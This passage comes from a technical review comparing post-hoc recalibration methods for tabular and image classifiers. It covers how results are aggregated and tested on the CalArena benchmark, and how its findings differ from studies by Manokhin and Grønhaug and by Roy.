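Manokhin and Grønhaug instead held data out of training. They used five-fold cross-validation on TabArena's 30 two-class datasets and, whenever a method needed a calibration set, sampled it from the four training folds. Their comparison therefore measures the benefit of recalibration minus the harm from training on less data. In CalArena, the classifier is the same before and after recalibration, so the comparison measures only the recalibrator's effect. A developer who can train only once faces the trade-off that Manokhin and Grønhaug measured.

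Out-of-fold predictions also create a mismatch between calibration and test scores. In TabRepo, each calibration score comes from a single model, but each test score is the average of all eight, which cancels part of the models' errors. Suppose the true log odds vary around zero with variance 4, and each model adds independent noise with variance 1. The best linear correction multiplies a single model's logit by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. Averaging eight such logits reduces the noise variance to 1/8, so the best factor becomes 4/(4 + 1/8) = 0.97. A recalibrator fitted to the single models would therefore pull the averaged scores too far towards 0.5. The mismatch is smaller for real models because they share most of their training data, which makes their errors more alike.

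In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues refit pretrained networks on all the training data instead of averaging eight models as they do for other methods, so the final network is fitted to about 14% more cases than the networks that produced the out-of-fold predictions.

How recalibrators compare also depends on the size of the calibration set. Out-of-fold calibration sets are as large as the whole training set, which helps flexible recalibrators. If only a tenth of the data is held out for calibration, simpler methods may do relatively better than they do in CalArena.

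### Win rates and average improvements

To combine hundreds of experiments into one ranking, Berta and colleagues compute each method's win rate, which is the share of the other methods it beats on an experiment, averaged over all experiments. They count the original scores as one of the methods. Without ties, the win rate is a rescaled average rank, equal to (m − average rank)/(m − 1) for m methods.

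A win counts the same whatever its size. In this invented example, the entries for the datasets are improvements in Brier score.

| Method | Datasets 1 to 3, each | Dataset 4 | Average improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible recalibrator | +0.0010 | −0.0200 | −0.0043 | 0.75 |
| Simple recalibrator | +0.0005 | +0.0005 | +0.0005 | 0.625 |
| No recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The flexible recalibrator has the highest win rate, although on average it does more harm than good.

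Win rates also depend on which methods are compared. If we add three weak recalibrators that each worsen the Brier score by 0.001 on every dataset, the simple recalibrator's win rate rises to 0.85 while the flexible one's stays at 0.75, which reverses their order. The win rate for no recalibration rises from 0.125 to 0.65. A win rate of 0.5 for no recalibration therefore reflects the choice of other methods as much as the value of recalibration.

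Average improvements account for the size of each improvement, but a few datasets can dominate them. If one of 104 datasets has an improvement of 0.1 and the others have none, the average is about 0.001. This variation between datasets makes the averages imprecise. In the two-class TabRepo experiments, the largest average improvement in Brier score was 0.0036, with a 95% interval of ±0.0039. One recalibrator may still be consistently better than another. Their separate intervals would not show this, because both tend to do well on the same datasets.

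Berta and colleagues compute intervals for win rates by resampling whole datasets when there are enough of them, because results for different models on the same dataset are correlated. TabArena has only eight multiclass datasets, so they resample its 84 multiclass experiments instead. If the results on each dataset were perfectly correlated, these intervals would be too narrow by a factor of √(84/8), or about 3.2.

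### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

*Structured Matrix Scaling* uses a standard pair of significance tests. To avoid treating related experiments as independent, it first averages the change in loss over all experiments on a dataset and then ranks the methods on each dataset. The Friedman test asks whether the average ranks R₁, …, Rₖ of k methods on N datasets differ more than chance would explain. Its statistic is

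12N/(k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4].

In the example with four datasets, the average ranks are 1.5, 1.75 and 2.75. The statistic is 3.5, with a p-value of about 0.17, so the data do not rule out that the three methods perform equally well.

If the Friedman test finds a difference, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

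q√(k(k + 1)/(6N))

apart, where q depends on the number of methods and the significance level. For 20 methods, about as many as in CalArena, and a level of 5%, q is 3.54. The required difference is then 2.9 ranks with 104 datasets, 5.4 with 30 and 10.5 with eight. With eight datasets, a method would have to be about ten places ahead of another on average. Counting 84 related experiments as independent datasets would lower the threshold to 3.2 and could produce false findings.

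The test limits false positives across all 190 pairs of methods at once. *MARS* (2026) describes it as conservative because it often misses real differences when there are few datasets. Methods joined by a line in the usual diagram of results may therefore still differ in quality.

Like win rates, the Nemenyi test uses only ranks. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) objects that the test treats small and large differences alike, and that adding or removing one method can change the conclusions about the others. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) demonstrates the second problem with seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Whether two classifiers differed significantly depended on which others were in the comparison, although the accuracies of the two stayed the same. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids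 this problem by using only the differences between the two methods being compared, and it takes some account of the size of those differences. Applying it to many pairs requires a correction for the number of tests.

### Fixed settings and full calibration

CalArena runs nearly every recalibrator with fixed settings, because tuning the slower ones on every experiment would take too long. This disadvantages methods whose penalties need tuning, such as Dirichlet calibration, and favors the boosted-tree recalibrators, which use cross-validation to decide when to stop adding trees. So a method's poor rank may reflect its default settings more than its formula.

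The Brier score and the log loss measure full calibration, so the rankings may not hold for someone who cares only about the top class. In the cat, dog and bird example, temperature scaling calibrated the top class but left most of the squared error of the whole vector.

All recalibrators in CalArena work from probabilities, because the tabular repositories do not store logits. On the image experiments, where logits are available, Berta and colleagues found that using log probabilities was never significantly worse than using logits for temperature, vector and matrix scaling. CalArena leaves out some newer methods, including Brenier isotonic regression, which was too slow, and the isotonic methods of Arad and Rosset, for which Berta and colleagues found no public code.

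## Results on tabular benchmarks

On two-class tabular problems, even the best recalibrators in CalArena improve the Brier score by less than 0.004 on average. The table gives the average post-hoc improvements for nine of the 19 recalibrators that Berta and colleagues tested. A negative value means the measure got worse. The binned estimate uses 15 bins.

| Recalibrator | TabRepo: Brier score | TabRepo: log loss | TabRepo: binned estimate | TabArena: Brier score | TabArena: log loss | TabArena: binned estimate |
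|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0127 | 0.0092 | 0.0025 | 0.0143 | 0.0089 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0122 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | 0.0143 | 0.0088 |
| Spline calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0080 | 0.0102 | 0.0022 | 0.0135 | 0.0084 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0030 | 0.0111 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.0139 | 0.0085 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.0030 | −0.1619 | 0.0110 | 0.0021 | −0.0302 | 0.0085 |
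| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0162 | 0.0141 | 0.0016 | 0.0128 | 0.0089 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0126 | 0.0067 | 0.0014 | 0.0123 | 0.0063 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | −0.1622 | 0.0181 | 0.0015 | −0.0291 | 0.0100 |
| Equal-mass binning | −0.0044 | −0.1251 | 0.0245 | −0.0030 | −0.0304 | 0.0126 |

The 95% intervals for the improvement in Brier score and log loss all include zero. For quadratic scaling on TabArena, for example, the improvement in Brier score is 0.0025 ± 0.0047. The intervals for the binned estimate exclude zero for all nine methods, but the binned estimate is the least reliable of the three measures.

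A few badly calibrated classifiers probably account for most of the average gain from recalibration. In the comparison of estimators on TabRepo, the median L1 calibration error for two classes was 0.012. If every score is off by 0.012, perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score by only 0.012², or about 0.0001. The win rates fit this explanation. On TabRepo, the original scores ranked 18th of 20 by average Brier score but won about half of their comparisons, and the best recalibrator's win rate was only about 0.6.

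The benefit of recalibration is clearer in the win rates on TabArena. Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and spline calibration each won more than 70% of their comparisons, while the original scores won fewer than half. The same three methods had the highest win rates on TabRepo. Their average improvements in Brier score differ by at most 0.0003, so there is little reason to prefer one over another.

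The choice between the two versions of Platt scaling matters more. Platt scaling applied to probabilities instead of logits improved the Brier score by only 0.0016 on TabRepo and 0.0005 on TabArena. On TabRepo, it won fewer comparisons than the original scores did.

Isotonic regression, its centred version and equal-mass binning all made the average log loss much worse, because they can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The exact figures depend on the limit used to keep the log loss finite. Venn-Abers avoids this problem, and on TabRepo it improved the log loss more than quadratic scaling or beta calibration did, although it did worse than both on the Brier score.

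### The best binned estimate and the worst Brier score

On TabRepo, equal-mass binning improved the binned estimate the most of all 19 recalibrators but had the worst result on the Brier score. It leaves at most ten different scores, which reduces the gaps that arise by chance in the binned estimate but increases the refinement error.

Both effects appear even if the classifier is already calibrated. Suppose its scores are evenly spread, with 9,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the same proportions as in TabRepo. The normal approximation used earlier for chance gaps gives an expected binned estimate of about 0.038 for the original scores. After binning, the test cases fall into ten groups of 100 instead of 15 groups of about 67, and the expected estimate drops to 0.033. But the true L1 error rises from zero to about 0.010, because the ten new values contain sampling error from the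 calibration set. The Brier score also worsens by 0.0010.

The false improvement is larger with smaller test sets. With 900 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the same calculation shows the binned estimate falling by about 0.017.

The same five methods improved the binned estimate most on both repositories: equal-mass binning, equal-width binning, Bayesian binning, scaling-binning and isotonic regression. All five produce curves with steps. On TabRepo, none of them ranked higher than 12th on the Brier score.

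Equal-mass binning ranked 17th of 20 on TabRepo and 18th on TabArena by average improvement in the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. Centred isotonic regression ranked first on TabRepo and quadratic scaling first on TabArena.

Equal-width binning did much less harm to the Brier score, improving it by 0.0009 on TabRepo and worsening it by 0.0002 on TabArena. A likely reason is that equal-mass bins are too coarse where one class is rare. Suppose 5% of cases have a true probability of 0.2, another 5% have 0.8, and the rest are close to zero. If the top equal-mass bin holds the cases at 0.2 and 0.8, it gives them all a score of 0.5, which adds 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 to the Brier score. Equal-width bins would keep the two groups apart.

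Centred isotonic regression removes the steps from isotonic regression's output, and this change alone raised the average improvement in Brier score by 0.0007 on TabRepo and 0.0006 on TabArena. Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth recalibrators are generally better than binning.

### Boosted trees as recalibrators

Recalibration is itself a classification problem, with the original probabilities as inputs, so any classifier can serve as a recalibrator. Berta and colleagues tried three boosting methods, with trees at most three levels deep.

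| Boosting method | Two classes, TabRepo | Two classes, TabArena | More classes, TabRepo | More classes, TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.0029 | 0.0018 | – | – |
| LightGBM | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | −0.0031 |
| XGBoost | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | −0.0009 | −0.0049 |

The values are average improvements in Brier score. CatBoost was too slow to run on problems with many classes.

Berta and colleagues conclude that general-purpose classifiers cannot compete with methods designed for recalibration, but this is too strong for CatBoost, given the two-class averages. CatBoost improved the Brier score more than temperature scaling or isotonic regression did on both repositories, and its improvement in log loss on TabRepo was the second largest of all methods. But on the Brier score it did not beat quadratic scaling or beta calibration, which have only three parameters each and are much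 simpler to fit.

In a separate experiment on the two-class TabRepo data, Berta and colleagues tested two restrictions on CatBoost, starting from 100 trees with default settings. One limited tree depth to three levels, and the other required that the corrected probability never fall as the original score rises. Each restriction improved the results, and combining them worked best. Both limit how closely the trees can fit chance variation in the calibration set.

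These results do not conflict with using CatBoost in V-ECE. Only the direction of each correction matters for the L1 error there, while recalibration also requires the correct size.

### More than two classes

Recalibration has a clearer benefit on the multiclass problems in TabRepo. In the table below, structured vector scaling is structured matrix scaling without the off-diagonal weights. The methods marked "one-versus-rest" recalibrate each class separately.

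| Recalibrator | TabRepo: Brier score | TabRepo: log loss | TabArena: Brier score | TabArena: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 ± 0.0039 | 0.0216 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.0052 ± 0.0035 | 0.0181 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Spline, one-versus-rest | 0.0052 ± 0.0035 | 0.0163 | 0.0003 | −0.0030 |
| Centred isotonic, one-versus-rest | 0.0051 ± 0.0035 | −0.1034 | 0.0000 | −0.2137 |
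| Vector scaling, no penalty | 0.0045 ± 0.0036 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | −0.0227 |
| Isotonic, one-versus-rest | 0.0045 ± 0.0036 | −0.1385 | −0.0006 | −0.2765 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 ± 0.0033 | 0.0151 | −0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0036 ± 0.0046 | 0.0120 | −0.0001 | −0.0086 |
| Venn-Abers, one-versus-rest | 0.0006 ± 0.0043 | −0.0002 | −0.0030 | −0.0081 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.0002 ± 0.0077 | −0.0501 | −0.0006 | −0.0278 |
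| Equal-mass binning, one-versus-rest | −0.0434 ± 0.0258 | −0.1674 | −0.0181 | −0.2654 |

On TabRepo, structured matrix scaling improved both losses the most and won more than 70% of its comparisons. The Brier score intervals for structured matrix scaling and temperature scaling both exclude zero.

Dirichlet calibration did slightly worse than temperature scaling, although it has far more parameters. Kull and colleagues (2019) found the opposite, but they tuned the penalties and included naive Bayes, on which Dirichlet calibration did especially well.

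The gains on the multiclass TabArena problems were close to zero. The best average improvement in Brier score was 0.0003, and the original scores ranked sixth of 18. Structured matrix scaling improved log loss by 0.0011 ± 0.0009, but this interval was calculated as if related experiments were independent. A wider interval that allowed for their correlation could include zero.

Recalibration improved the log loss by 0.014 on the two-class TabArena problems but by only 0.001 on the multiclass ones. One reason may be that Berta and colleagues used AUROC to select models only for the two-class problems.

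Penalties still mattered on TabArena. Without them, vector scaling left the Brier score almost unchanged but raised the log loss by 0.0227, which suggests a small number of very confident mistakes. With the structured penalties, it slightly lowered the log loss.

Methods that treat each class separately do best when there are few classes. On TabRepo datasets with three classes, the one-versus-rest spline beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. As Berta and colleagues added datasets with four, five and six classes, structured matrix scaling became clearly better than the spline.

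Equal-mass binning fails badly with many classes because a class's top bin can hold more cases than the class has. With ten bins, the top bin for each class contains a tenth of all cases. If a class makes up 5% of the data, at most half of the cases in its top bin can belong to it, so its corrected score cannot exceed 0.5 before the scores are divided by their sum, even for cases that the classifier identified with near certainty. Equal-mass binning lowered accuracy on TabRepo by 4.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, where each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, the limit is about 0.01. An image is in the top bin of about 100 classes on average, many of which receive nearly equal scores, and accuracy fell by 74 percentage points.

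Image networks with fewer classes gained much more from suitable recalibrators than the tabular models did. Across 20 multiclass image experiments, structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by 0.052 and temperature scaling by 0.041. On ImageNet, every one-versus-rest method worsened the Brier score, while ensemble temperature scaling improved it by 0.0042.

### Significance tests on TabRepo

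*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* reports an earlier and larger set of 1,365 multiclass experiments, covering every combination of seven types of classifier, 65 TabRepo datasets and three train-test splits. Structured matrix scaling improved the average Brier score by 0.0046, compared with 0.0024 for temperature scaling and 0.0023 for Dirichlet calibration. The corresponding improvements in log loss were 0.0210, 0.0148 and 0.0089.

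In the Friedman and Nemenyi tests on log loss, structured matrix scaling was significantly better than every other method. Structured vector scaling did not differ significantly from Dirichlet calibration, unpenalized vector scaling or unpenalized matrix scaling. Temperature scaling was the only recalibrator that did not differ significantly from no recalibration.

Matrix scaling without penalties raised the average log loss by 0.064 and increased the loss on almost half of the datasets, while structured vector scaling lowered the average by 0.017. The tests, which use only ranks, did not distinguish the two methods, but the difference in log loss would matter to someone who has to recalibrate a single classifier.

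The same paper's 2,184 two-class experiments cover 104 datasets. Quadratic scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0034, compared with 0.0026 for Platt scaling on logits and 0.0018 for temperature scaling. Its log loss was also significantly better than that of every other method tested. The comparison did not include spline calibration or three-parameter beta calibration, the two methods that nearly matched quadratic scaling in CalArena.

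Berta, Holzmüller, Jordan and Bach developed structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, ran these experiments and built CalArena. The two sets of TabRepo results use the same datasets and mostly the same classifiers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The multiclass TabArena experiments use other data, but the gains there are too small to confirm much.

The researchers ran structured matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration with fixed penalties, although the inventors of Dirichlet calibration recommend tuning its penalties for each dataset. The results therefore show that structured matrix scaling is the better choice without tuning, but not how large its advantage would be over tuned Dirichlet calibration on tabular data.

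### Why Venn-Abers does better in another study

In a January 2026 study, Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 classifiers on TabArena's 30 two-class datasets with five recalibrators: Venn-Abers, beta calibration, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Pearsonify, a recent package that builds intervals around predicted probabilities. They did not help develop the methods that lead in CalArena.

| Recalibrator | Average change in log loss | Share of cases with lower log loss |
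|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression raised the log loss slightly and Pearsonify raised it a great deal. Venn-Abers again did best on the Brier score, lowering it by 4.1% on average, followed by beta calibration with 3.9% and isotonic regression with 3.7%. Manokhin and Grønhaug did not run significance tests, so the small lead of Venn-Abers over beta calibration may be due to chance.

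In CalArena, Venn-Abers ranked only ninth of 20 by Brier score on both repositories. Part of this difference arises because Manokhin and Grønhaug tested fewer methods, leaving out quadratic scaling and splines. The choice of loss also matters. By log loss, Venn-Abers beat beta calibration on TabRepo in CalArena too, but was behind it on TabArena.

The 21 classifiers that Manokhin and Grønhaug tested, without tuning, include naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a simple neural network. Before recalibration, these three tended to have worse log loss than always predicting the share of positives, so recalibration can improve them greatly. The TabArena part of CalArena contains only models rated highly on the leaderboard, and Berta and colleagues used tuned settings.

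**Relative changes.** Suppose recalibration lowers the log loss of naive Bayes from 2.0 to 0.4 and raises that of a strong classifier from 0.30 to 0.31. The relative changes are −80% and +3%, which average to −38% even though the strong classifier, which most people would use, got worse. Relative changes are also asymmetric, because a loss can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount. A method that halves the loss in one case and doubles it in another has an average change of +25%, so the average favours methods that rarely fail badly. Manokhin and Grønhaug found fewer extreme failures with Venn-Abers than with beta calibration, which probably explains why Venn-Abers came first on average despite improving the log loss less often.

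**Training data.** Manokhin and Grønhaug, unlike Berta and colleagues, took the calibration cases out of the training data, and their AUROC results give some idea of how much this harmed the ranking. Beta calibration and Platt scaling normally apply an increasing function to the scores, which keeps the cases in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. Any change must then come from training the classifier on fewer cases. The AUROC fell more often than it rose with every recalibrator, but with beta calibration it rose by 0.06% on average. Losing the calibration cases therefore seems to have done little harm to the ranking on average. For a particular strong classifier, the effect of losing them on the log loss could still be larger than the small benefit of recalibration.

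The weak result for Platt scaling may have a separate cause. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe the method as a logistic function of the classifier's score and refer to scikit-learn's implementation. If they used probabilities as the scores, they tested the version that also did poorly in CalArena.

### Strong and weak classifiers

In the experiments of Manokhin and Grønhaug, the classifiers that seldom gained from recalibration, such as TabICL and CatBoost, were already among the best. Before recalibration, TabICL's average rank among the 21 classifiers was 2.5 and CatBoost's was 3.8. Recalibration generally lowered the log loss of linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier, but raised that of CatBoost. TabPFN was an exception among the strong models because it ranked higher with beta calibration than without.

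CalArena reports more favourable results for recalibrating strong models, with win rates above 0.7 for the best methods on the same 30 datasets. These win rates pool 11 kinds of network, so they don't show that TabICL itself improved. But they suggest that recalibration can help a strong classifier when it doesn't reduce the data available for training, at least if the developer chose the classifier's settings by AUROC.

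ExtraTrees may be one of the classifiers that gain most from recalibration. Structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by an average of 0.0046 for the seven classifiers in the earlier TabRepo study and 0.0063 in CalArena, which added ExtraTrees. If nothing else had changed, ExtraTrees would have to improve by about 0.018 to explain the higher average. The same calculation gives 0.016 for temperature scaling. However, CalArena counts one experiment per classifier and dataset instead of three, which could also have changed the average.

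Recalibration also adds computing time, which matters most for pretrained networks such as TabICL and TabPFN. They are slow at making predictions, and fitting a recalibrator requires predictions for the whole calibration set. In the experiments of Manokhin and Grønhaug, Venn-Abers increased the average processor time for predictions by 140%, while beta calibration left it almost unchanged.

### Class-weighted trees

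Developers often give more weight to the rarer class during training, which can make good classifiers badly calibrated. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) examined this effect on a dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom had cancelled their contracts. Roy trained five kinds of tree ensemble, fitted the recalibrators on a fifth of the training data (about 1,130 cases), and repeated the experiment with 15 random splits. The table gives the average binned estimates with 15 equal-width bins.

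| Classifier | Original | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Random forest | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| ExtraTrees | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.034 | 0.086 |
| Balanced random forest | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.113 |
| CatBoost | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.116 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest estimated L1 calibration error for four of the five classifiers. Temperature scaling did not improve the two worst-calibrated classifiers and made ExtraTrees worse.

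Roy attributes the failure of temperature scaling to class weighting, which pushes the scores into two clusters, near 0 and near 1, that a single temperature cannot correct. A simpler explanation is that temperature scaling has no intercept. There are 2.77 loyal customers for every one who left, so balanced weights count each leaver 2.77 times. A classifier that minimises the weighted log loss then gives odds 2.77 times too high. A true probability of 0.05 becomes a score of 0.13, and 0.70 becomes 0.87. Correcting the low score requires a temperature below 1, while the high one requires a temperature above 1. A true probability of 0.27 becomes a score of 0.5, which no temperature can change. Platt scaling on the logits would correct all three scores by subtracting log 2.77, or 1.02.

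Platt scaling helped the two worst-calibrated classifiers but made gradient boosting and random forests worse. Applying Platt scaling to probabilities harms nearly calibrated scores in this way, so applying it to logits might have worked better here.

The lead of isotonic regression is also uncertain. All these results come from a single dataset with about 1,400 test cases. At that size, a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores would have a binned estimate of about 0.032, which is close to all five values for isotonic regression, so the test cannot measure how much error remained. The binned estimate also favours methods that merge scores. In CalArena, isotonic regression ranked fourth on TabRepo by this measure but only 12th by Brier score. This bias is much too small to explain the large improvements for CatBoost and the balanced random forest, but it could explain the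 small differences between isotonic regression and Platt scaling.

The same study shows why the correction matters for decisions. Roy assumes that an offer to keep a customer costs $50 and that losing one costs 24 monthly bills. For a customer with a $50 monthly bill, the offer is worthwhile if the probability of leaving is above 50/(24 × 50), or about 0.042. Consistent with this, Roy found that the cheapest thresholds for a recalibrated gradient boosting model were between 0.04 and 0.07. If the odds were 2.77 times too high, using a threshold of 0.042 on the original scores would mean making offers to customers whose true risk is as low as 1.6%.

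### Size of the calibration set

*Structured Matrix Scaling* sorts the 104 two-class TabRepo datasets into five groups by calibration set size. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling on logits and quadratic scaling performed similarly in the groups with small calibration sets, but quadratic scaling performed best in those with larger ones. We would expect this if its third parameter corrects an error too small to detect with few calibration cases.

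The paper divides its multiclass results into four groups by calibration-set size, and separately into four groups by number of classes. Structured matrix scaling, whose penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, had the best average rank in every group, while matrix scaling without penalties varied widely in performance.

The groups contain different datasets, so differences other than size may have contributed to these trends. A more direct test would be to fit each recalibrator to calibration sets of increasing size, using one classifier and one dataset.
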